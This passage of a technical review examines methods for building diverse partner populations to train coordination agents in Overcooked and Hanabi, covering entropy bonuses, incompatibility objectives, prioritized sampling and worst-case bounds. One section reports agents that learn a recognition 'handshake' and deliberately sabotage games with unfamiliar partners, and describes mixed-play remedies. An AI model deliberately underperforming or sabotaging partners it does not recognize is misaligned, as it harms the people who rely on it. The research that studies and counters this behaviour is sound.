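| 0.02 | 174.2 / 1.029 | 137.8 / 1.093 | 121.7 / 1.171 |
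| 0.03 | 154.0 / 1.134 | 133.6 / 0.957 | 0.13 / 1.715 |
| 0.04 | 137.0 / 1.194 | 81.0 / 1.460 | 0 / 1.791 |
| 0.05 | 137.1 / 1.127 | 24.5 / 1.703 | 0 / 1.791 |

On Counter Circuit, the partners make about six soups a game at an entropy weight of 0.02. At 0.03 they make one soup in about 150 games, and at 0.04 they make none. Their entropy of 1.791 is almost exactly the maximum.

At weights of 0.04 and 0.05, the score stays at zero and entropy stays above 1.7 throughout training. Since the partners began by acting at random, the simplest explanation is that they continued to do so. Five partners with different habits could also have an average policy this close to uniform, but the training curves make that unlikely.

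Even at these weights, cooking well would earn more reward than acting at random. At $\alpha = 0.03$, five partners that always act at random each collect $0.03 \times 1.79 \times 400 \approx 21.5$ points a game, about the value of one soup. Partners that cook as well as those trained without the bonus would collect 129 points from soups alone. The difficulty is probably in learning to cook. An untrained partner already receives nearly the maximum population bonus. To learn to cook, it has to become more predictable and immediately lose some of that bonus, while the first delivery comes only after a long chain of correct actions.

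This would also explain why the Cramped Room partners still score 137 at $\alpha = 0.05$, while the Counter Circuit partners score almost nothing at $\alpha = 0.03$. The bonus for random play is a similar share of the score that partners reach without any bonus, 18% in Cramped Room and 17% on Counter Circuit. But Cramped Room is small, so partners can complete a soup by chance much sooner early in training. If this explanation is right, it may help to start with a low weight and raise it once the partners can make soup.

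These results can't be interpreted without the score column. In the AAAI 2023 version, Zhao and colleagues report only the entropies in their table and conclude that the reward "effectively increases the entropy of the population". The Counter Circuit partners that never cooked have the highest entropy in that table.

### Choosing a weight

A practitioner should try several weights, always including zero, and plot the task score and population entropy for each. The task score must exclude the bonus, or a population that earns nothing from cooking will still seem to make progress. Plotting both over the whole of training also helps, because high final entropy could mean that the partners developed varied habits or that they learned nothing.

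The steps between weights should be small. Testing only 0.01 and 0.1 would miss the edge on Counter Circuit, which lies between 0.02 and 0.03. Each weight also needs several random seeds because the scores vary so much between neighbouring weights.

Zhao and colleagues used weights that differ fourfold between layouts of the same game, so published weights are at best a starting point. The right α also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a soup were worth 2 points instead of 20, α would have to be ten times smaller to have the same effect. It also depends on the number of actions, which sets the maximum entropy.

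Plots of score and entropy can show which weights are too high, but not which of the remaining weights is best. A weight that lowers the partners' scores by 10% may be worthwhile if it produces conventions the final agent would otherwise never encounter. Finding out requires training a final agent with each population and testing it with held-out partners. These should be different from the partners used to report the final results, since otherwise the weight is fitted to the test.

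### Measuring how much the partners differ

Researchers should report the two parts of population entropy, average individual entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence, separately. This takes little extra computation, because the training program already computes every partner's action probabilities.

The result depends on which states one includes, since a partner's probabilities are largely untrained in states that it never visits. Elsewhere in their study, Zhang and colleagues compare how their final agent behaves with partners of different skill, keeping only states that the agent visited more than ten times with partners at every skill level. A similar filter could restrict the comparison of partners to states that all of them visited more than ten times. It would miss partners that differ mainly in where they go, so one should also compare how often each partner visits each part of the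 kitchen.

An average can hide duplicates, so it is also worth finding the most similar pair. Besides FCP and MEP, Zhang and colleagues measured CoMeDi, which trains partners to be incompatible with one another, and their own partners, which learn by self-play on many different kitchens without a diversity bonus:

| Population | Average divergence | Closest pair on any layout |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 0.299 | 0.089 |
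| FCP | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

The population with the lowest average has the most distinct closest pair. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods that reward diversity may lead the partners to converge on a few conventions, each shared by several partners. For MEP, the evidence is mainly the near-duplicates on Forced Coordination.

To get a sense of scale, suppose two cooks choose between two pots. If one cook uses the top pot 55% of the time and the other uses it 45% of the time, their divergence is 0.005. FCP's closest pair on Forced Coordination has a divergence of 0.112, which would correspond to about 73% and 27%. A few games would be enough to tell the 73% and 27% cooks apart, but not the 55% and 45% cooks.

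But 0.005 is an average over states, and two cooks would also reach it if they did opposite things in about one state in 140 and behaved identically in the rest. The difference matters if that state is the first corner of a ring, where one cook goes left and the other goes right. So a low figure is a reason to look more closely at a pair before discarding one of them. A quick test is to let the two play together. If they score much less than each does with its own copy, they have different conventions.

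### Watching the partners play

Comparing what each partner does in a state with more than one sensible move also helps. Zhang and colleagues did this with their own partners on Counter Circuit, using a state in which a cook holding an onion stands just below the right-hand pot, facing left. Some partners tend to move left, while others turn up towards the pot or use it. Comparing partners in one such state can show more about their conventions than averaging over thousands of states where they are waiting or have only one sensible move.

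Zhao and colleagues made a video of their populations with and without the bonus. Without it, the two cooks in each kitchen move in step most of the time, and all five pairs follow similar routes. With the bonus, the cooks are less synchronised and harder to predict. One cook passes two plates in a row, and a cook in another pair behaves in what Zhao and colleagues call a "highly unexpected way".

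A single recording isn't enough to tell whether a partner's action is a habit or random. If a cook passes two plates in a row in most of its games, a final agent can learn to expect it, but if the cook did so once by chance, the agent can only learn to tolerate mistakes. Several games with each partner, from the same starting position, would show which it is.

Counting the jobs that each partner does is also useful. Teiletche and colleagues counted how often each of their final agents put onions in pots, started the cooking, scooped up soup and served it. The same count for every partner in the population would show whether the partners divide the work in different ways or only move around the kitchen differently.

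## Other ways to make the partners differ

Suppose such a count shows two cooks who only carry onions. One reaches the pot by the left side of a wide kitchen and the other by the right, and each has a teammate who serves the soup. Under population entropy, the two cooks differ at every junction where one turns left and the other right. But a final agent can work with both by serving the soup, so the second cook adds little to its training.

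Researchers have tried comparing partners by their whole games, their scores, their preferences or written descriptions of what they do. Comparing whole games still counts the two onion carriers as different. The other approaches mostly avoid that mistake but create new problems.

### Whole games

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in a game. Their method, TrajeDi, rewards the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners' distributions over trajectories $\tau$:

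$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_i} \left[ \log \frac{P(\tau \mid \pi_i)}{\frac{1}{K} \sum_j P(\tau \mid \pi_j)} \right].$$

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the partner's action probabilities and the probabilities of the game's chance events. The chance-event probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The divergence reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when no two partners can produce the same trajectory.

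TrajeDi corrects one fault of the entropy bonus. Two cooks who circle a ring in opposite directions get a very small entropy bonus if they differ only in their first step. TrajeDi gives them the full $\ln 2$ because their games are never the same. However, it also gives the two onion carriers $\ln 2$, so replacing one of them with a cook who serves soup would not increase their score.

Because a single trivial action in a long game can earn the whole bonus, Lupu and colleagues add a discount, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. When the measure compares partners at a given step, an action $k$ steps away counts with weight $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the formula above, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the current action counts. A lower discount reduces the credit for one odd action, but it does little to reduce the credit for two routes that differ at many steps. In *Generating Teammates for Training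 Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) tried five discounts from 0 to 1 and found that tuning the discount did less to prevent trivial differences than rewarding a measure based on scores.

Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi on a one-step game in which one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. The players score 1 if they pick row 1 or 2 with column 1, or if they pick a row and column with the same number from 3 to 10. Near misses in rows 3 to 10 score 0.02, and all other combinations score nothing. The researchers trained 50 populations of two partners, each alongside a final agent that had to play well with both. With the TrajeDi bonus, the final agents settled on column 1 and got the full score with final agents from other runs. Without the bonus, they did only slightly better than chance.

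Column 1 is the only choice that lets two partners differ and still suit the same final agent, because one can pick row 1 and the other row 2. The bonus steered training towards a convention in which the partners' difference was harmless, like the two routes to the pot. That could only happen because the final agent trained at the same time as the partners, whereas MEP freezes the partners before training the final agent. The result therefore doesn't show that TrajeDi finds rival conventions. The game also can't show whether comparing trajectories works better than comparing actions, because each trajectory is a single action.

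Zhao and colleagues object that the gradient of this objective, which is used to update each policy, has high variance. This is probably because the divergence depends on a product of hundreds of probabilities. If one partner gives each action in a 400-step game a probability 5% higher than another partner does, the whole trajectory is about 300 million times as likely under the first. Small changes in a policy can therefore make the result vary greatly from one sampled game to the next. The divergence also gives only one number for the whole game, which doesn't identify the actions that made the partners differ, whereas the entropy bonus rewards each action separately.

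### Incompatible partners

Testing each onion carrier with the other's teammate would show that the choice of route doesn't matter, because these mixed teams would serve as many soups as before. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, turn this test into a training objective. Their method, LIPO, rewards each partner for scoring well with its own teammate and badly with everyone else's:

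$$\max_{\pi_i} \; J(\pi_i, \pi_i) - \lambda \max_{j \neq i} J(\pi_i, \pi_j).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is a team's joint policy, so the two players can have different roles. The second term counts only the most compatible of the other teams, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose each onion carrier scores 200 with its own teammate, the mixed teams also score 200, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The second team's objective is then $200 - 0.25 \times 200 = 150$. Now suppose the second team's players exchange jobs, so that the first serves and the second carries onions. Swapping teammates then produces one pair that only carries onions and another that only serves, and neither makes soup. The objective rises to 200, so training favours the new division of labour over the new route.

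The same difference in routes matters in a kitchen shaped like a narrow ring, where cooks going opposite ways block each other. Mixed teams score badly there, so LIPO correctly counts the two routes as different conventions. Comparing actions alone can't distinguish this kitchen from the wide one.

Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies must differ, but different policies can still be compatible, and LIPO does not reward producing those as separate partners. They suggest an extra term to add some of this variety within each partner. Each policy receives a random code and earns a reward when a second network can predict the code from the policy's behavior. One partner could then carry onions by several routes. In a game where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks, they found that four partners covered all the landmarks with or without this term.

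Even this objective can produce partners with the same preference. On their project page, Charakorn and colleagues show eight partners from one run in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Two prefer tomato and carrot salad and another two prefer chopped lettuce, which leaves six distinct preferences. The duplicates may still divide the jobs differently.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a mathematical reason for seeking incompatible partners. Let $S(D)$ be the average score that the best-matching member of a set of conventions $D$ would get with the partners one might meet. Adding a convention $\pi_n$ to the existing set $D_{n-1}$ then gives

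$$S(D_n) \ge S(D_{n-1}) + p(\pi_n) \left[ J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \max_{j<n} J(\pi_n, \pi_j) \right],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability of meeting a partner that follows $\pi_n$. With such a partner, the best available score rises from the cross-play score to the self-play score. With any other partner, the best score can't fall, because the old conventions are still in the set. LIPO at $\lambda = 1$ maximises the part in square brackets, but ignores $p(\pi_n)$. A convention that no real partner would ever follow can therefore score highly.

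### Sabotage and mixed play

A partner can be incompatible with others because it recognises them and deliberately plays badly. In an example from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, a cook starts the game by putting a plate in a strange place, a signal the paper calls a handshake. Its own teammate has learned to pick the plate up. If the plate stays where it is, the cook must be playing with someone else, so it sabotages the game, for instance by standing still until the end.

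The right-hand onion carrier could use this trick without changing its job. Its own team would lose a few steps moving the plate and still score nearly 200. The mixed team would score close to zero, so the LIPO objective would rise from 150 to nearly 200. The population would then appear to contain two conventions, when it contains one convention and a signal that teammates use to recognize each other.

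In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured this behaviour with a simplified version of LIPO. They trained new agents to play well with their own copies and badly with one existing agent. A quarter of the training games paired a new agent with the existing one and reversed the sign of the new agent's rewards. The researchers counted sabotages, which they defined as playing a card that the agent knew could not be played. In Hanabi, playing three unplayable cards ends the game with a score of zero.

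The new agents still scored about 23.9 out of 25 with their own copies. With the agent they had trained against, they averaged between 1.1 and 2.4 sabotages per game, depending on which of four existing agents it was. They also averaged 1.6 with the agents they had not trained against, compared with about 0.06 for an ordinary strong agent playing with itself. So they had mostly learned to lose with any partner that wasn't their copy. They would have seemed skilled and highly diverse to anyone who looked only at self-play and cross-play scores.

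In a poster on LIPO, Charakorn and colleagues warn that their agents have an incentive to act against anyone who behaves differently, and so might be unsuitable for playing with people. They expect a final agent trained with these agents to suit people better, since it has to comply with whatever each partner is doing. That is plausible when the partners follow real conventions, but complying with a saboteur means learning the password that gets it to cooperate, which is of no use with a person.

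The method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, called CoMeDi, counters sabotage with mixed play. It trains partners one at a time and keeps the earlier ones frozen. To train $\pi_n$, it finds the earlier partner $\pi^*$ with which $\pi_n$ scores best, and minimises

$$-J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*).$$

The weight $\alpha$ here applies to compatibility, not to entropy. The last term is the score from mixed play, which works as follows:

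1. The program picks a random step in the game.
2. Until that step, it draws the players' actions at random from self-play or cross-play, and it discards the rewards.
3. From that step on, the new partner plays with its own copy, and training rewards it for scoring well.

A cook that sees nobody has moved the plate can no longer conclude that it should lose on purpose, because the game may be about to switch to self-play, and standing still would then lower its reward. Loo and colleagues achieve a similar effect by starting simulated self-play games from situations that mixed teams reach.

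*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* tests the idea in a game called Balance Beam, in which two players stand on a line of five positions. Both must move at every step. They earn points for landing on the same position, and a step off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention scores 1.37 with a scripted player that leans right but only 0.38 with one that leans left. A useful second convention should therefore work with the left-leaning player. The table shows how the second convention changes with the weight of mixed play:

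| Mixed-play weight β | Score with its own copy | Score with the first convention | Mixed games where a player steps off | Score with the left-leaning player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1.0 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed play, the second convention is the least compatible with the first, but also the worst partner for the left-leaning player. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 gives the best results. At 1.0, the second convention plays exactly like the first in 24% of their games together, so too much mixed play brings back the duplicates the method is meant to prevent.

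Cui and colleagues propose another remedy, which suits games with hidden information. At each step, their program randomly decides whether to treat the partner as a copy or as the existing agent, then reinterprets the game so far to match that choice. Their agents averaged at most 0.1 sabotages per game. But Overcooked has no hidden information, so the program would have no other interpretation to choose from.

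Even genuinely incompatible conventions may not be the ones that people use. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* compared eight CoMeDi conventions with the situations that arose when 25 people played on Coordination Ring. Of the situations that clearly matched one convention, 50% matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play. Two of the seven conventions that CoMeDi added accounted for another 40%, and three matched almost none. CoMeDi found some conventions that self-play had missed, but much of its population rarely matched how these people played.

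### Partners that need different replies

A best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with it. Rahman and colleagues call a difference between partners superficial if the same policy is a best response to both. Serving the soup is the best response to both onion carriers, so by this definition they differ only superficially.

Their measure, best-response diversity (BRDiv), uses a table of scores. The program trains a separate reply to each partner, and the entry $C_{ij}$ is the score of partner $i$ with the reply to partner $j$. Then

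$$\text{BRDiv} = \sum_i C_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} (C_{ii} - C_{ij}) + \sum_{i \neq j} (C_{ii} - C_{ji}).$$

The first sum rewards partners that do well with their own replies. The other two reward a drop in the score when a partner is paired with the wrong reply or a reply with the wrong partner. For the two onion carriers, all four entries are 200, so the differences are zero and BRDiv is 400. If one of them served soup instead, the two mismatched entries would be zero and BRDiv would be 1,200.

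BRDiv's use of a separate best response lets a specialist be part of a successful team. In MEP's first stage, each agent plays with a copy of itself, so a cook that only carries onions would deliver nothing. BRDiv can pair that cook with a best response that serves the food, so the team still scores.

Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence that partner populations with higher BRDiv tend to produce better final agents. In two small games, one about meeting in a corner of a grid and one about collecting food together, the correlations between a population's BRDiv and the final agent's score were 0.77 and 0.80. Populations trained for other kinds of diversity sometimes had high BRDiv too, but in some runs several of their partners went to the same corner.

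BRDiv did worse in a cooking game when the test partners were scripted cooks who could do only part of the job, such as preparing ingredients or delivering dishes. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to BRDiv's training partners being too competent. The objective rewards high scores, and a cook who sticks to one job will often score less than one who also helps elsewhere. So although BRDiv allows a cook who only handles onions, it may never produce one. The penalty on mismatched pairs also creates the same incentive for sabotage as in LIPO, and BRDiv has no mixed play to counteract it.

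*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) constructs an example in which LIPO and BRDiv both score the wrong population higher. Two agents must meet in one of four corners, and a robust final agent needs to train with partners for all four. With a weight $\alpha$ on incompatibility, that population gets a LIPO score of $36 - 48\alpha$. A population with two partners for one corner and two for another gets $40 - 40\alpha$. The second score is higher by $4 + 8\alpha$, so LIPO selects the wrong population for every positive $\alpha$. The example is artificial, but it shows that tuning the weight can't always fix a measure of this kind.

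### Hidden preferences

All these methods produce partners that try to score well with someone. A person may also have preferences that the game doesn't reward, such as a dislike of fetching dishes. Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains partners with such preferences. As Loo and colleagues describe it, the program gives each partner a random set of extra rewards for particular events in the game, on top of the normal reward. If $w_{ie}$ is the extra reward that partner $i$ gets for event $e$, its reward at each step is in effect

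$$R_i = R + \sum_e w_{ie} \, n_e,$$

where $n_e$ counts how often the event occurred at that step. The program trains each partner together with a best response that learns to work with it, and adds the pair to the pool.

A partner with a large reward for putting onions in pots and a penalty for picking up dishes will tend to become an onion carrier. Two onion carriers that use different sides of the kitchen would count as products of the same preference under HSP, unless the designer had listed an event for using the left or right side. HSP gives partners no incentive for sabotage, because it never penalises them for working well with others.

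Choosing the events is difficult. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* objects that someone has to specify the possible rewards in advance, which may be impractical in a complex environment. If the list of events omits direction of travel, HSP will produce clockwise and counterclockwise cooks only by chance. Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour, so a cook who gets 5 extra points per onion may act just like one who gets 6.

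### Strategies described in words

Teiletche and colleagues use a language model to specify how the partners should differ. They start from the example of two chefs who move differently but both only carry onions. They argue that rewarding such differences in trajectory can produce a population that moves in varied ways but doesn't cover the strategies a final agent needs to know.

Their method, PopGen, works in two stages. First, a language model reads a description of the game and writes many more behaviours than necessary, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in the pot. The model then selects the best of them. Teiletche and colleagues measure the variety of the selection by converting each description into a vector of length 1, $e_k$, whose direction represents its meaning. Diversity is the average distance between the vectors:

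$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k < l} \sqrt{2(1 - e_k^\top e_l)}.$$

In the second stage, the model turns each description into a Python program that plays the game. The program plays several test games, and another model judges from screenshots and game records whether the cook behaved as described. If too few games pass, a third model suggests corrections and the first tries again. The final agent then trains with the finished programs.

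Descriptions of the two onion carriers would probably have similar vectors, so PopGen would be unlikely to include both. This could be a weakness on a narrow ring, where cooks described as "carries onions clockwise" and "carries onions counterclockwise" would block each other despite their similar descriptions.

The programs also don't always follow their descriptions. In Overcooked, the judge accepted 63% of the test games on average, so the partners differ less reliably than their descriptions do. Teiletche and colleagues also had a language model write reward functions from the same descriptions and trained partners on them, but only 41% of those games passed. HSP may have the same problem, since a partner can collect a reward for an event without adopting the strategy the designer intended.

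To test the effect of population size, Teiletche and colleagues trained final agents on a large Overcooked kitchen with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct partners. They copied partners to bring each pool up to eight members, so that every final agent got the same amount of training. They repeated the process five times for each size. The final agents then played with four scripted cooks. One only filled the pot, one filled it and started the cooking, one fetched a dish and served, and one waited by the pot to serve.

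With one or two distinct partners, every final agent scored about zero with at least one of the scripted cooks. With three or more, the average score with the worst-matched cook rose sharply, to as much as 39. Adding the fourth partner raised the average score over all four cooks by 34%, and further partners added little. The pool's diversity rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. Part of that rise is automatic, because two copies of the same partner have a distance of zero.

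The result fits the onion example, in which a final agent trained only with onion carriers never needs to fetch an onion itself and fails when it meets a cook who is waiting to serve. Training with a few partners who do different jobs can prevent this, but not reliably. In the main experiment, with four distinct partners, the worst-case score averaged 31.2 over five runs with a standard deviation of 44.6, so some final agents must still have scored close to zero with one of the cooks.

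The choice of test partners also favours PopGen. The four scripted cooks differ mainly in the jobs they do, and a written description captures that kind of difference well. None of them sticks to one direction when moving around the kitchen, so the experiment can't show whether PopGen's populations lack such conventions.

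## Training the final agent against the population

With the partners frozen, training the final agent is an ordinary learning problem. The program repeatedly picks a partner, has it play with the final agent, and updates the final agent. The main decision left is how often to pick each partner. Zhao and colleagues give more games to the partners that the final agent scores worst with. This prioritised sampling is the second part of MEP, and they support it with a mathematical argument that the final agent should also work with people.

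The final agent needs some way to tell its partners apart. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lets its final agent use everything that has happened in the game so far, and Teiletche and colleagues give theirs a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. Zhao and colleagues list no such memory in their network settings, so their agent probably reacts only to the current state. In Overcooked, that state still shows where the partner stands, which way it faces and what it holds.

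### Why uniform sampling favours easy partners

If every partner gets the same number of games, the final agent learns to maximise its average score across them. Suppose four partners in a ring-shaped kitchen walk clockwise and a fifth walks counterclockwise. An agent that always walks clockwise scores 160 with each of the four and 20 with the fifth, an average of 132. An agent that waits to see which way its partner goes loses a little time but scores 130 with everyone. Uniform sampling therefore slightly favours the agent that always walks clockwise, even though it does badly with one partner in five.

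Zhao and colleagues also worry that easy partners dominate the agent's updates. The simplest learning rule multiplies each game's update by the total reward, so a game with eight soups counts eight times as much as a game with one. PPO weakens this effect by comparing each game's reward with the expected reward. But if the final agent never scores with a certain partner, the two always match and the agent learns nothing. More games with that partner don't help until the pair scores by chance.

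### The rank-based rule

Zhao and colleagues first consider making each partner's probability proportional to 1 divided by its score with the final agent. This works badly when a score is close to zero. If five partners score 200, 180, 160, 140 and 2, the last one gets 95% of the games. So they use only the order of the scores. The partner with the highest score has rank 1, the partner with the lowest has rank $K$, and the probability of picking partner $i$ is

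$$p_i = \frac{\text{rank}_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \text{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets the strength of the priority. For five partners, the chances are:

| Partner | β = 0 (uniform) | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Second easiest | 20% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Second hardest | 20% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Hardest | 20% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

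Zhao and colleagues use $\beta = 3$, and in their ablation test the best scores required both this priority and the entropy bonus. In the ring example, the counterclockwise partner now plays in 55.6% of the games with the agent that always walks clockwise. That agent's weighted average falls to 82, while the agent that adapts still averages 130.

Ranks don't reflect how far apart the scores are. If all five scores are within a few points of each other, the partner with the lowest score still gets 55.6% of the games, even though the difference may be due to chance. This usually corrects itself, because the extra practice raises that partner's score and another partner drops to the bottom.

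The real population has 15 partners, counting the saved stages. The hardest partner gets 23.4% of the games, the five hardest get 79%, and the five easiest get 1.6%. The easiest partner gets one game in 14,400, or about two in 27,500 games, the length of one partner's own training. The final agent could forget how to play with that partner long before a new game lowers the recorded score. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) describes a similar method that prevents this by picking a partner at random 5% of the time.

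Giving priority to partners with whom the agent scores poorly has become common. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes this as typical of research on coordination with people, citing MEP as an example. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) applies MEP's priority to clusters of similar partners instead of individual partners. PopGen (2026) creates its partners differently but still uses the rank-based rule. Teiletche and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and use four partners, which get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the games. They use the same $\beta$ and number of partners when they train MEP for comparison, so their version prioritizes low scores less strongly than the original.

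### The worst score in the population

If the program always picked the hardest partner, the final agent would be training to raise its lowest score:

$$\max_{\pi_A} \; \min_{i} \; J(\pi_A, \pi_i).$$

Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as a smooth approximation of this aim. At any moment, the rule trains the agent to raise a weighted average of its scores. With 15 partners and $\beta = 3$, the lowest score has 23.4% of the weight, so the weighted average lies between the ordinary average and the lowest score.

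Their lemma covers the extreme case, in which the program always picks the hardest partner. It assumes that the score with each partner changes smoothly as the agent's parameters change, that the agent learns in sufficiently small steps of fixed size, and that training converges. The agent then ends up close to a local maximum of its lowest score with any partner, a point where no small change to its parameters would raise that score.

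Zhao and colleagues then conclude that prioritised sampling gives a worst score at least as high as uniform sampling would. That would follow if the agent had found the highest possible worst score, but the lemma shows only that it reaches a local maximum. Prioritised sampling could leave the agent stuck at a worst score of 60 when uniform sampling would have reached 80. The lemma is therefore a reason to expect better worst scores from prioritised sampling, but it doesn't guarantee them.

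Raising an agent's worst score can also lower its average score by more than the gain is worth. Suppose four partners always pull lever 1, a fifth always pulls lever 2, and each pair plays only once. An agent that always pulls lever 1 scores 0.8 on average and 0 at worst. An agent that tosses a coin between the two levers scores 0.5 on average with every partner. The second agent has the better worst score, but whether it does better with strangers depends on how many of them pull lever 2. Designers can't estimate that from the population, because they didn't sample it from the people who will use the agent.

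### The guarantee for people

Zhao and colleagues extend the worst-case argument from the population to a human player. It has three premises:

1. The final agent scores at least $C$ with every partner in the population.
2. One of these partners, $\pi_i$, is very close to the person's policy, $\pi_H$. For every action in every state,
$$\left| \frac{\pi_H(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a \mid s)} - 1 \right| < \varepsilon.$$
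3. The game lasts $T$ steps, and no game has a negative total score. Zhao and colleagues leave the part about negative scores unstated, but it holds in Overcooked.

The probability of any particular game is a product of the probabilities of its steps. Replacing the partner with the person changes one factor per step, and each of these factors shrinks to no less than $1 - \varepsilon$ times its old value. Every possible game is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ times as likely with the person as with the partner. Since no game has a negative score, the average score can't shrink by more than this:

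$$J(\pi_A, \pi_H) > C (1 - \varepsilon)^T.$$

The bound is correct, but it is only useful for a tiny $\varepsilon$. The table shows what remains of $C$ after the 400 steps of an Overcooked game, and how close the person has to be to a partner that takes some action half the time:

| ε | Person's probability of that action | Share of $C$ guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% to 55% | Practically 0% |
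| 0.01 | 49.5% to 50.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.001 | 49.95% to 50.05% | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 49.995% to 50.005% | 96% |

If the final agent scores at least 100 with every partner in the population, it is guaranteed only 1.8 points with a person whose action probabilities are within 1% of one partner's. That is less than a tenth of what one soup is worth. Checking that a person is this close to a partner is also unrealistic, because measuring a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes a million observations of the person in a single state.

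Rare actions make the condition even harder to meet. If a partner takes an action once in 10,000 times and the person takes it once in 1,000, the ratio is 10, so $\varepsilon$ must exceed 9 and the bound is meaningless. The condition also covers states that the partner never visited in training, where its probabilities are arbitrary. A single partner has to match the person in every state, so someone who moves like one partner and divides the work like another matches neither. The argument also assumes that the person's choices depend only on the current state, but people remember what their partner did and adapt to it.

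The entropy bonus does nothing to bring a partner this close to a person, because it contains no information about how people play. Suppose two partners use the top pot 90% and 10% of the time, and a person uses it 60% of the time. The person uses the bottom pot four times as often as the first partner does, so $\varepsilon$ must exceed 3 even for the closer of the two partners. A partner that chose each pot half the time would be much closer, with an $\varepsilon$ just over 0.2, but an $\varepsilon$ of that size still guarantees nothing after 400 steps. The claim by Zhao and colleagues depends on the population being "diverse and representative enough", and the bonus addresses only diversity.

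Villin and colleagues prove a similar bound that still applies when one of the two policies never takes some actions. They add up the differences between the two policies' action probabilities in each state and take the largest total. If this total is below $\varepsilon$, the two scores differ by less than $\varepsilon T^2 R_{\max} / 2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. In Overcooked, with $R_{\max} = 20$, the bound is 1.6 million times $\varepsilon$, so even with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 the loss could be as large as 1,600 points, which is several times what any pair scores.

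Such bounds are very pessimistic. Villin and colleagues also tested agents on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They created 512 new opponents within $\varepsilon = 0.5$ of the training opponents. Their bound allows a loss of up to 11.25 points with these opponents, but the agent trained to maximize its worst score got 3.00 with the worst of them, the same as its worst score in training. An agent with a useless bound may therefore still do well with people, but tests are needed to find out.

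### Hard partners and bad partners

The final agent may score low with a partner because the partner follows a convention the agent hasn't learned, or because the partner plays badly with everyone. The rank-based rule treats both cases alike. Villin and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, training concentrates on partners with whom every agent gets the lowest possible score, and the final agent learns nothing.

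MEP is prone to this problem because its 15 partners include five beginners. If the beginners score lowest, the final agent plays 79% of its games with them, although they probably differ little from one another. The effect depends on the kitchen. In Cramped Room, the final agent can make soup alone and learn to stay out of a beginner's way. In Forced Coordination, it can't deliver anything if its partner controls the pots and does nothing useful. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that the final agent scores low with incompetent partners whatever it does, so it learns little from them about how to work with competent ones.

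Training with weak partners does not in itself harm the agent. Strouse and colleagues found that untrained and half-trained partners greatly improved FCP. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that training with delayed and inconsistent partners did not reduce the agent's later performance with competent ones. That study trained each type of agent ten times and ran 96,000 test games, so the result is unlikely to be due to one lucky run. But neither finding shows that the agent should play most of its training games with weak partners.

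How difficult the training partners should be seems to depend on the task. Wang and colleagues train new partners to expose the final agent's weaknesses, and also give those partners an adjustable reward for being competent. On Counter Circuit, the final agent did best with unfamiliar partners when this reward was moderate. In a food-collecting game, more competent training partners were always better.

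Selecting partners carefully also reduces the problem. Teiletche and colleagues warn that incoherent partners can teach the final agent habits that are useless or harmful with realistic partners. PopGen checks its partners before the final agent trains with them, which makes the rank-based rule safer to use.

### Comparing with the best possible teammate

A common reply to the objection is to rank partners by regret, which compares the final agent with the best possible teammate. If $\pi_i^*$ is the best response to partner $i$,

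$$\text{regret}_i = J(\pi_i^*, \pi_i) - J(\pi_A, \pi_i).$$

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) explains the appeal of this measure in single-agent training, where it leads to tasks that are difficult but still possible. A hopeless partner has low regret because nobody could do much better with it. The following made-up example applies the rank-based rule with $\beta = 3$ to three partners, first by lowest score and then by highest regret:

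| Partner | Score with final agent | Best possible score | Regret | Games by lowest score | Games by highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
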